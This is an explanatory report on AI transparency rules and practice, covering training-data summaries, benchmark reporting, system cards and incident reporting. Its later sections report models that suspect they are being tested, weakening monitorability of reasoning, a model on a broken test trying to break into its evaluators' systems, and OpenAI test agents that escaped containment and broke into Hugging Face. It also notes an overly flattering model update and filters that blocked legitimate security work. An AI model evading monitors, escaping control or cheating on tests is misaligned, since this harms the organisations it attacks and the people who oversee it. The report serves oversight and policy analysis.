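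A lookup service would avoid much of the difficulty of compiling a complete list. A copyright owner would supply the text of her book, and the developer would search its data for that text without having to identify every other owner. The Commission recommends a limited version, in which developers would voluntarily tell copyright holders, on request, whether they scraped and used content from a particular website.

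A search by book would still need a definition of what counts as a match. Shen and colleagues point out that searching for identical wording misses paraphrases, translations and copies with typing errors, so a developer could truthfully report no match for a book it had used in translation. Answering queries also costs money and could reveal how the developer assembled its data. These problems are reasons to specify the search method and limit the number of requests, but they do not show that a lookup is impossible. Olmo 3's developer has gone further by releasing the model's pre-training data for anyone to search.

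### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on the EU market. It follows the template's headings, and some entries are specific. OpenAI ticks the highest size band for text, images, audio and video, and gives 6 August 2026 as its latest collection date. It names its crawler, GPTBot, which website owners can block, and discloses that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 produced some of the synthetic data.

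Other entries are much weaker. OpenAI reports using public datasets of text, images, video and audio, but the only large one it names is Common Crawl, for text. Under the 3% rule, that list can be complete only if OpenAI used at least 34 public datasets each for images, video and audio, all of them small. This is possible, but readers cannot tell whether it is true.

OpenAI names kinds of websites, including "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals", rather than listing the domains it scraped. On licensing, it adds its own box marked "Other" instead of ticking yes or no, and refers to broad partnerships. It dates its crawling from about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded, and does not explain who collected the earliest material.

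OpenAI's answers on user data could mislead someone reading quickly. It ticks "no" for data from users' interactions with the model and "yes" for data from its other products. It then explains that these include ChatGPT, and that it may train on people's use of them, subject to their privacy settings. The "no" may be literally true if nobody outside the company had yet used the model, but a ChatGPT user who wants to know about her conversations has to read the second answer.

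Google's AB 2013 statement is broader still. Shen and colleagues report that it covers products from Search to YouTube, and that Google concedes its datasets "may include or reference" copyrighted material. A statement that broad doesn't help a customer compare two Google models. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, also criticises Google for using one EU summary for a whole family of models despite significant differences in how it trained them.

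Anthropic publishes separate summaries for models within a family, so readers can see how the models differ. Shen and colleagues also judged its AB 2013 document the most detailed of the three companies', with some information on how Anthropic acquired and processed its data. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic states that its crawler follows robots.txt and avoids pages that require a password or sign-in. But the Dublin lab found no scraped domains listed in Anthropic's EU summary, although Reddit had sued the company in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments. The lab also objects to Anthropic's statement that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, which leaves the rest undated.

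The summary for Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, is a better example to follow. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe a PDF that covers four models, follows the template closely and fills in every field. The developer states which sections do not apply, so readers do not have to guess whether it did nothing or forgot to answer. The paper's main criticism is that some fields contained irrelevant information.

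Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3, a small open model, also scored well, especially on public datasets. Its one avoidable fault was that it listed models on the market that had generated synthetic data under models not on the market, and left out the field where they belonged. A reader could still find the information, but software comparing summaries field by field would record it wrongly.

The developers of Apertus and SmolLM3 had an easier task than OpenAI because the reviewers treated most of the questions on scraping and user data as not applicable to them. Neither developer had to list scraped domains. The two documents show that a small team can describe public datasets properly, but they give a large company no example to follow for the list of scraped domains, which is the entry it is most likely to leave vague.

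### How the Dublin team graded the summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues, whose work Mozilla funded, broke the template into 242 checks. For each one, a reviewer gave 1 for sufficient information, 0.5 for partly sufficient and 0 for insufficient, then weighted the score by the item's importance. A second reviewer verified the scores. The team averaged them into a transparency grade, which combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and a usefulness grade, which combines accessibility (whether readers can get the information) and comprehension (whether they can interpret it).

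Their first search, in January 2026, found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. According to the team, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not respond. The researchers graded four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, though they were not sure Microsoft intended it as its official summary.

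| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 92.90% (A) | 97.14% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | 88.02% (B+) | 71.11% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | 86.97% (B+) | 94.74% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | 82.50% (B+) | 86.01% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | 33.30% (D) | 24.54% (F) |

Bielik, a Polish model, lost points because its developer sent readers to separate papers for details of the public datasets. Microsoft left whole sections out of its document for Phi-4, and answered a question about public data by writing that it follows all laws on personal information. Bria scored high partly because the template requires little information about licensed data, the only kind Bria reported using. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) argues that well-funded laboratories should be able to do what small open-source groups have done.

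By 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, the lab had found 39 summaries and judged that 20 more were missing. Most of the summaries it had graded received a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Most developers that used Common Crawl did not identify the version, and none listed the websites they had scraped. Mistral did not name its crawler, so website owners could not tell which crawler to block. Some summaries were hard to find. OpenAI, for example, linked to its summary from a general help page about the AI Act, not from its model documentation.

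The lab's usefulness scores for *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026), an earlier OpenAI model, were 70.73% for the section on synthetic and other data, 24.1% for scraped data and 7.69% for public datasets. A copyright holder would probably read the lowest-scoring sections first.

A later count on the lab's website, *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes models released in September 2026. It lists 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models whose summaries appear to be missing. Of the graded summaries, 11 earned B+ or better for usefulness and 27 earned D+ or worse. GPT-6 Astra's summary received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Gemini 3 Pro's C+ and C, and Claude Opus 5's C and D+. The count now includes Meta, DeepSeek and ByteDance among the companies that have published summaries.

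These grades measure the quality of the documents, so a low grade does not prove that a developer broke the law. The team counted optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who volunteered more. It also chose the weights itself and had not yet tested the method with copyright holders or regulators. The reviewers could not compare the summaries with the training data, so a well-written false summary could score highly. The count of missing summaries is preliminary, partly because it is not always clear which models a published summary covers. The finding that developers omitted domain lists is firmer, because the template explicitly calls for them and anyone can check whether a summary includes them.

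### Writing one entry badly and well

OpenAI's whole entry for large public datasets reads: "The training data for GPT-6 Astra includes text from Common Crawl." Common Crawl has published many versions of its archive, collected at different times and containing different pages. Without knowing the version, a website owner cannot tell whether OpenAI's copy included her pages.

An imaginary developer could write this instead:

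> We used only the English, French and Polish pages from Common Crawl version CC-MAIN-2025-05, collected in January 2025 [link]. We removed duplicates, sites on our adult-content blocklist, and sites whose robots.txt file excluded our crawler on 1 March 2025. This left about 400 billion tokens, which we first used for training in April 2025. The pages include copyrighted text and personal information.

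The website owner can now search the index of that version for her pages. If they are there, she can check whether she had opted out by 1 March. She cannot be sure that the developer used them, since it may have removed them as duplicates, but she can ask. A researcher could download the same version and study what the developer left out by choosing only three languages.

The template already requires the name, the link and an explanation of how the developer selected part of a dataset. The other details help satisfy AB 2013, which covers collection dates, first use, cleaning, copyright and personal information. The entry takes little effort if engineers record these facts when they download the data, but it may be impossible to write two years later, after the filtering software has changed and the people who ran it have left.

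Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that knowing what a dataset contains reveals little about why that content was included or how anyone could contest it. For example, developers do not disclose how their crawlers prioritise pages, and research suggests that this ordering can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Orr adds that dataset documentation, written afterwards, tends to make a messy series of decisions look orderly, so readers cannot see that the developer could have chosen differently.

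AB 2013 requires developers to give some reasons, namely how the datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned the data. Orr's criticism still holds in practice, because a company can satisfy both requirements with a phrase such as "to improve quality". The EU template requires less because the Commission wanted to protect the way developers curate their data. Reasons are also harder to verify than a version number. A company can invent a respectable reason later, so a dated note from the time of the decision is better evidence.

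The imaginary developer could add one sentence: "We chose these three languages because they are the only ones in which our staff could check the quality of the text." A Czech company considering the model would then know that the developer left out Czech because its staff couldn't check it, not because they had tested Czech text and found it unsuitable. The company could offer to supply reviewers, or choose a model whose developer already has Czech reviewers.

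## Reporting how a model was tested

Only a test can show how well a model writes Czech, though a description of the training data can warn a Czech company that nobody checked the Czech text in it. Developers publish most test results in model cards or system cards, often as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Readers can learn little from a score unless they know how the testers obtained it.

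When a report leaves out details of a test, readers can miss that a score is too high or too low. A developer advertising an ability wants a high score, so readers should check for anything that could have inflated it. If the test measures a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the developer would prefer a low score, so readers should ask whether the testers tried hard enough to get the model to show that ability.

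### A checklist for test results

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth a whole point. Information counts only if it appears in the developer's own report, so that readers don't have to search for it elsewhere. The score measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer can score well by describing a poor test honestly.

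Most of the criteria would suit tests of other abilities too. The table groups the main ones.

| Reader's question | What STREAM asks the developer to report |
|---|---|
| What was the test for? | The ability and the threat it relates to; a sample question and answer, with dangerous details removed |
| Which model did they test? | The version, whether it matches the released one, and which safeguards were active |
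| How did they draw out the ability? | Prompts, tools, supporting software, extra training, limits on computing, attempts to get round safeguards |
| How did they score it? | Number of questions, answer format, changes to the usual method, who or what graded the answers |
| How certain is the score? | Number of runs, a confidence interval, results under other conditions |
| How do people perform? | Number of participants, their qualifications, scores, time and resources, or a reason for having no human comparison |
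| What would a given score show? | Scores that would indicate the ability is present or absent, and whether the developer chose them before the test |
| What did the developer conclude? | The conclusion, the evidence for it, results that would have changed it, and how long staff had to consider them |

Llama 4 shows why the exact version matters. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, as its announcement mentioned, rather than the model people could download. The downloadable version ranked far lower when LMArena added it, so a company that chose Maverick for its advertised ranking would have got a different, lower-ranked model.

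Safeguards also make test scores harder to interpret. If a model refuses to answer questions about pathogens, its low score may reflect the refusals more than a lack of knowledge, and an attacker may find a way around them. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend testing the model both with and without safeguards. Removing safeguards does not always raise scores. OpenAI's o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, possibly because removing them had damaged its other abilities.

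How hard testers try to draw out a model's ability, which researchers call elicitation, can change the conclusion. An imaginary model in the STREAM paper scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with added supporting software, and 63.7% when the testers also raise its computing limit and take the best of five attempts. Another of the paper's examples gives human experts an average of 62%. If those figures came from the same test, a developer could report a model well below expert level or slightly above it, depending on which condition it published.

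Counting the best of several attempts raises a score even if the model has not improved. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five. The higher figure is relevant to an attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise a working answer, but much less so to a doctor who reads one summary of a consultation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers report about elicitation, and records that Anthropic gave some best-of-five results for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

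Comparisons with humans need the same care, because "above expert level" could mean that the model beat three biologists who had ten minutes and no internet access. Setting a threshold in advance matters because a developer that sees the score first can find a reason to accept it. In one STREAM example, the developer decides before testing that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would lead to more testing, because a good score on multiple-choice questions does not prove that a model can help in a real laboratory.

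STREAM has no criterion for train-test overlap, the presence of test questions in the training data. Suppose 40 of a test's 200 questions were in the training data, and the model gets 36 of those right and 96 of the other 160. Its published score would be 66%, but its score on the questions it had not seen would be 60%. A developer should report how it searched for overlap, how much it found, and the score without the overlapping questions. Overlap makes a model look better than it is to customers comparing products. In a test of dangerous abilities, it makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is usually a safer mistake than making it look less dangerous.

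STREAM also has no separate criterion for who ran the test, although it covers who wrote and graded the answers. A developer's own staff know the model well but work for a company that wants to release it. Outside testers are more independent but often have less time and less access.

### How published reports scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed available. For each test, the researchers counted how many of the relevant criteria the report met at least partly. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

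Developers could have filled many of the gaps in their reports by copying each other. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each partly met by at least one report. For example, on a virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. No report met any of the other seven criteria. None included a sample question, gave full details of elicitation, or specified which results would have led to a different conclusion about the model's abilities.

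Some omissions changed how the results looked. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that it had improved but not whether its abilities were worrying. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

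OpenAI also used an easier version of that virology test. It asked models for one correct answer, but the test's creators later published a paper that recommended asking for all of them. On the easier version, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. On the recommended version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the answer format, but to interpret the scores, a reader would also have needed to know that this format could hide an improvement.

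Anthropic reported results from a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons without giving an example question, so readers could not tell whether a correct answer was a fact anyone could look up or a workable plan. The test was also small. If a model got 20 of the 33 right, and the questions were a random sample of those the testers might have asked, its true level could be anywhere from about 45% to about 75%. Running the same questions again would show how consistent the model is but would not broaden the sample.

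All three reviewers had helped write STREAM, so they were grading the companies against their own idea of a good report, which the companies had not yet seen. They reduced the risk of bias by discussing every judgment and inviting the companies to object. The scores are most useful for showing which details developers tended to leave out. They are a poor guide to today's reports, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

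### What a clean result proves

Developers sometimes report that a model never failed a particular safety test. The number of trials determines how reassuring that is. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives about 5.8% for 50 trials and about 0.6% for 500. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation.

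A developer that reports "no failures" after 50 trials cannot rule out that the model fails about once in every 17 uses. If the true failure rate were 2%, the model would still pass all 50 trials 36% of the time. Even after 500 trials without a failure, the model could still fail about 6,000 times in a million uses. The developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below one in 10,000.

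The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Ten prompts repeated five times each make 50 trials but cover only ten situations. If users of a medical app often speak with strong accents and the testers used only clear recordings, adding more clear recordings would narrow the interval around the wrong failure rate. A useful report would read: "We found no failures in 500 different recordings, chosen at random from last year's consultations at two clinics." A buyer could then calculate the upper limit and judge whether those clinics resemble its own.

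### What the law requires developers to report

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to summarize in their transparency reports their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under their frontier framework. It does not require them to publish the tests themselves. A developer could probably comply by writing that it had assessed biological risk under its framework, found the risk below its threshold, and used one outside evaluator. Readers could not tell from this whether the testers had seriously tried to draw out the model's dangerous biological capabilities.

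The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. That gives a developer a reason to describe weak evidence cautiously, but it does not specify which details to include. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident involving certain kinds of misuse or loss of control could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. The error rate of a medical transcription app, for example, would not belong in this part of the report.

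The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires developers that have signed it to report much more, but mainly to the EU's AI Office. They must give the office a model report covering all test results relevant to systemic risk.

| Fact about the tests | SB 53 transparency report | EU model report |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Summary | All relevant results |
| Tasks and scoring | Not specified | Description |
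| Elicitation | Not specified | Description |
| Model versions | Not specified | Comparison of scores |
| Human baseline | Not specified | Comparison, where applicable |
| Runs and uncertainty | Not specified | Not listed separately, but part of describing how the developer ran the tests |
| Examples | Not specified | At least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant test |
| Outside testers | Extent of involvement | Their access and resources, and any available reports |
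| What would change the conclusion | Not specified | Foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the risk would fail |

Requiring random examples stops a developer from choosing five flattering ones, and the office can ask for more examples. An official who reads the examples might notice that the model refused every question, or that a software fault cut off its answers, even when the final score looked normal.

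The Code also requires testers to try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as the attackers they are worried about, and to give the model the tools it is likely to have in real use. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests, including design and analysis.

The public may see little of this. Signatories publish a summary of the model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive information. A hospital deciding whether to buy a model has no right under the Code to see the five examples. The system card remains the main source on testing for most readers.

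### Reading Anthropic's 2026 system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, explains in its opening summary that the two names refer to the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Every result needs to be labelled with the right name, because a low biology score for Fable may reflect those safeguards more than the model's knowledge. The Mythos score is the better guide to what someone could get from the model by defeating Fable's additional safeguards.

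The first paragraph of the summary also contains a claim of "improved capabilities for novel mathematical and scientific reasoning", with no score, comparison or number of trials. That is normal in a summary, but a company that wants to repeat the claim to its customers should first find the tests behind it and check their conditions against the STREAM list. It makes sense to start with the three items that no developer supplied in 2025: a sample question, the full elicitation details, and the results that would have changed the conclusion.

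This takes time because the card runs to more than 200 pages. Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews system cards, concentrates in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* on what has changed since earlier cards, because new ones now appear so often. A busy buyer could do the same, as long as it compares the test conditions before the scores. If Anthropic had given the new model more computing time or better tools, part of any improvement in the scores would come from the test conditions.

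These details are easy to get wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, is dated 9 June, and its change log lists corrections published on 11 June. Several concerned facts that a reader needs to interpret a result.

In the original card, Anthropic labelled figures in three sections Mythos instead of Fable, so readers would have been mistaken about which safeguards were in place. It also reported that Fable 5 performed best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at "max effort", when the correct setting was "high effort". A customer relying on the card might have chosen the maximum setting and got worse results. The correction also shows that testing at the highest setting does not always reveal a model's best performance.

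In another entry, Anthropic acknowledges a contribution by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, to a virology test. The log does not describe the contribution, so readers cannot tell whether the centre supplied questions, ran the test or checked the results. Anthropic also reports fixing "a minor error" in its description of one figure but does not state what the error was. Anyone who had quoted that description would have to compare the two versions of the card to find out whether the change mattered.

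A dated public log is still much better than silent editing. Anthropic could improve its log by giving the old and new wording whenever it corrects a result, as it did for Vending-Bench.

### Late and missing reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, saying the release was experimental. It published a short card in April. The version that Reed and colleagues graded is dated 27 June, three months after the release.

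In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google had promised to be open about how it assessed the risks of its most advanced models. The company replied that it had kept its promises and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone safety testing, including by outside bodies. Both claims could be true of the testing itself, but the lawmakers' complaint was that the public could not see the evidence when it mattered.

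Meta published a model card with Llama 4 in April 2025, but the card described the tests for dangerous abilities only in general terms and gave no scores. The omission was more serious because Meta had released the weights. Google could have withdrawn Gemini if a later report had revealed a problem, but Meta could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required frontier developers to publish their transparency reports by the time they deploy a model. Calling a release "experimental" would probably not exempt it. The law exempts giving a model to others only if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, and a company would have trouble arguing that about a product open to the general public.

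The EU Code allows more delay. Signatories must normally send the AI Office their model report by the time they put the model on the market, but a developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it first sends an interim report. The interim report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable but need not include the test results, so officials may have to wait three weeks after a release to check the explanation against those results.

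These rules would not have fixed the Llama 4 report. Meta's published figures imply that the two models it released took roughly 2 x 10^24 and 4 x 10^24 operations to train, not counting the larger model that helped to train them. Both are far below California's threshold and below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Meta also has not signed the Code. Anthropic now routinely publishes a long card with each major release, but it was already one of the more detailed reporters in 2025, so its record is weak evidence that other developers now report more promptly.

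### Models that suspect a test

Even a prompt and complete report is a reliable guide to real use only if the model behaves much the same way in tests. That assumption is becoming harder to defend. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports a test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

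OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which summarises a report in The Decoder. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicions of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic said this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

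The 96% figure leaves little evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. It does not mean that the model behaved well only because it suspected one, since a model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would. Suppose a developer reports no failures in 500 trials, and the model considered that it might be in a test in 96% of them. If only the other 20 trials count, the true failure rate in unsuspecting use could be as high as 14%, compared with 0.6% if all 500 count. The 14% is a pessimistic limit, and those 20 trials may be unusual in other ways, but a reader who sees only "0 out of 500" cannot know that the limit depends on which trials are counted.

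To detect whether a model suspects it is being tested, researchers usually read the text it generates as it reasons, so they may miss suspicions that never appear there. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Recent models can solve harder problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what their reasoning reveals. A falling rate of stated suspicion could therefore mean that tests have become more realistic, or that models have stopped stating their suspicions.

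Models also sometimes try to pass a test in ways the testers did not intend. UK AISI describes a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve because staff had set it up wrongly. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. On a solvable test, a model that succeeded in this way could get a high score for an ability it lacks. The institute built software to detect cheating but warns that the software may miss some attempts, so the institute's counts of cheating are minimums.

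STREAM's 28 criteria, from 2025, do not cover either problem. The EU Code covers part of the first, because it requires signatories to minimise the risk that a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms. A developer could report how often its model's output raised the possibility of being tested, how it looked for cheating, and whether excluding those trials changed the results. It could also make the tests harder to recognise by giving the model realistic data and tools. OpenAI supplements its fixed tests by monitoring models during training and when its own staff use them. If a developer publishes its findings from such monitoring, readers can compare the model's behaviour in the tests with its behaviour outside them.

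## Reporting on deployment, model changes and incidents

A system card describes a model at release. People then use the model for months or years, while the developer adjusts its safeguards, trains it further and eventually withdraws it. The law requires developers to disclose much less about this period than about the release.

### What developers disclose after release

| Subject | Required | Often voluntary |
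|---|---|---|
| Permitted and forbidden uses | Intended uses and general restrictions, at release (SB 53) | How the developer enforces them |
| Changes to a model | New report for a "substantially modified" frontier model (SB 53) | Notes on smaller changes |
| Withdrawal | No date or notice period in SB 53 | Retirement schedules |
| Training on user data | Yes or no (EU training-data summary) | Share of users who opted out |
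| Actual use | Not covered by SB 53 | Studies of what people use the model for |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Confidential risk summaries (SB 53) | Public accounts, usually after an incident |

Developers enforce their rules on use mainly by closing accounts and running filters that block suspicious requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that these filters can also block legitimate work. While investigating a break-in in July 2026, the company sent records of the attack to commercial models, but their filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives vetted security teams wider use of its models (OpenAI, 2026). A security firm choosing a model would want to know how often its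 filters block legitimate work, but SB 53 does not require developers to publish that figure.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too flattering. California's SB 53 now requires developers to publish a new transparency report when they release a "substantially modified" frontier model, but it does not define the term. Large developers must explain in their frontier frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so two companies could classify similar changes differently.

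Changes to the software around a model can matter as much as changes to its weights. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how readily a model tries to compromise the computers running an evaluation. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. The figure is OpenAI's own and covers one kind of misbehaviour, but it suggests that a developer could greatly alter a product without changing the weights, and arguably without having to publish a new report. A useful change log would therefore include changes to instructions and filters.

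Users may get little notice when a developer withdraws a model. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, though it kept the model available through its API. A clinic that had to test a replacement would need more than two weeks.

The EU's training-data summary covers training on users' conversations, as in OpenAI's entry on ChatGPT, but developers mostly choose whether to publish what people use their models for. Anthropic's Economic Index, a recurring study, sorts samples of conversations with its Claude models by the kind of work people are doing. The conversations are private, so outsiders cannot check the sorting against them.

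### Confidential summaries of internal use

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the models companies use internally are often more capable than their public ones and may have fewer safeguards. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for these summaries and for incident reports.

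The public does not see the internal-use summaries. California's public-records law exempts them, and Cal OES must limit access to staff who need the information. The state may pass incident reports to legislators and federal agencies, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries. New York's law will let its new oversight office share such summaries with other government agencies, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

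Some secrecy makes sense because a summary might describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed. But outsiders cannot tell whether companies are filing at all. At a hearing in August 2026, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Cal OES could publish which companies have filed and when, without revealing anything about their models.

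SB 53 also sets no minimum standard for the assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty to report whatever an assessment finds gives companies a reason to assess less thoroughly. The law does require large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they assess risks from internal use, and to follow those frameworks.

### When a developer must report an incident

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena describe the three definitions as identical. They cover four kinds of event:

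- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

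This bar is high enough that the theft of a frontier model's weights would not be reportable if it caused no death or injury. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of harm, and its reporting deadlines depend on which kind occurred.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days | Cal OES |
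| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it did | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| California and New York | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU Code | Learning of the model's role in serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
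| EU Code | The same, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | The same, for a death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | The same, for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |

A developer's on-call team should first ask whether anyone is in immediate danger, because such danger can start the 24-hour reporting period. It should then record when staff learned each fact. In New York, the reporting period can start before the developer has confirmed an incident. Under the EU Code, a reasonable suspicion that the model was responsible can be enough to start it, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains for critical infrastructure. A company subject to all three sets of rules should count from the earliest possible date.

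The first report can be short. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether it involved internal use. Developers may amend the report later but do not have to. The EU Code requires an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Signatories must keep their incident records for at least five years, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, so developers have less reason to wait until they are certain before reporting.

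### The Hugging Face break-in: who learned what, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. This timeline draws mainly on the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What people learned or disclosed |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
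| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to a hacking evaluation; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have compromised an internal software service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 11–13 July | The break-in at Hugging Face reaches its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in, without knowing which model was responsible; it has already told law enforcement |
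| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the earlier activity at the Black Hat security conference |
| 10 August | A Cal OES official tells legislators that the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold |
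| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

OpenAI told the public within a day of linking its agents to the break-in. If the reporting rules had applied, with deadlines counted from 20 July, the report would have been due by 23 July in New York, 25 July under the EU Code and 4 August in California. The much longer delay was the roughly eight weeks between the first observation in late May and the discovery on 20 July. The leaders handling the problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

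OpenAI's two documents of 26 August describe this failure slightly differently. The technical report says early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the accompanying blog post says they "should have". OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who must escalate a concern and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

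### Why California did not require a report

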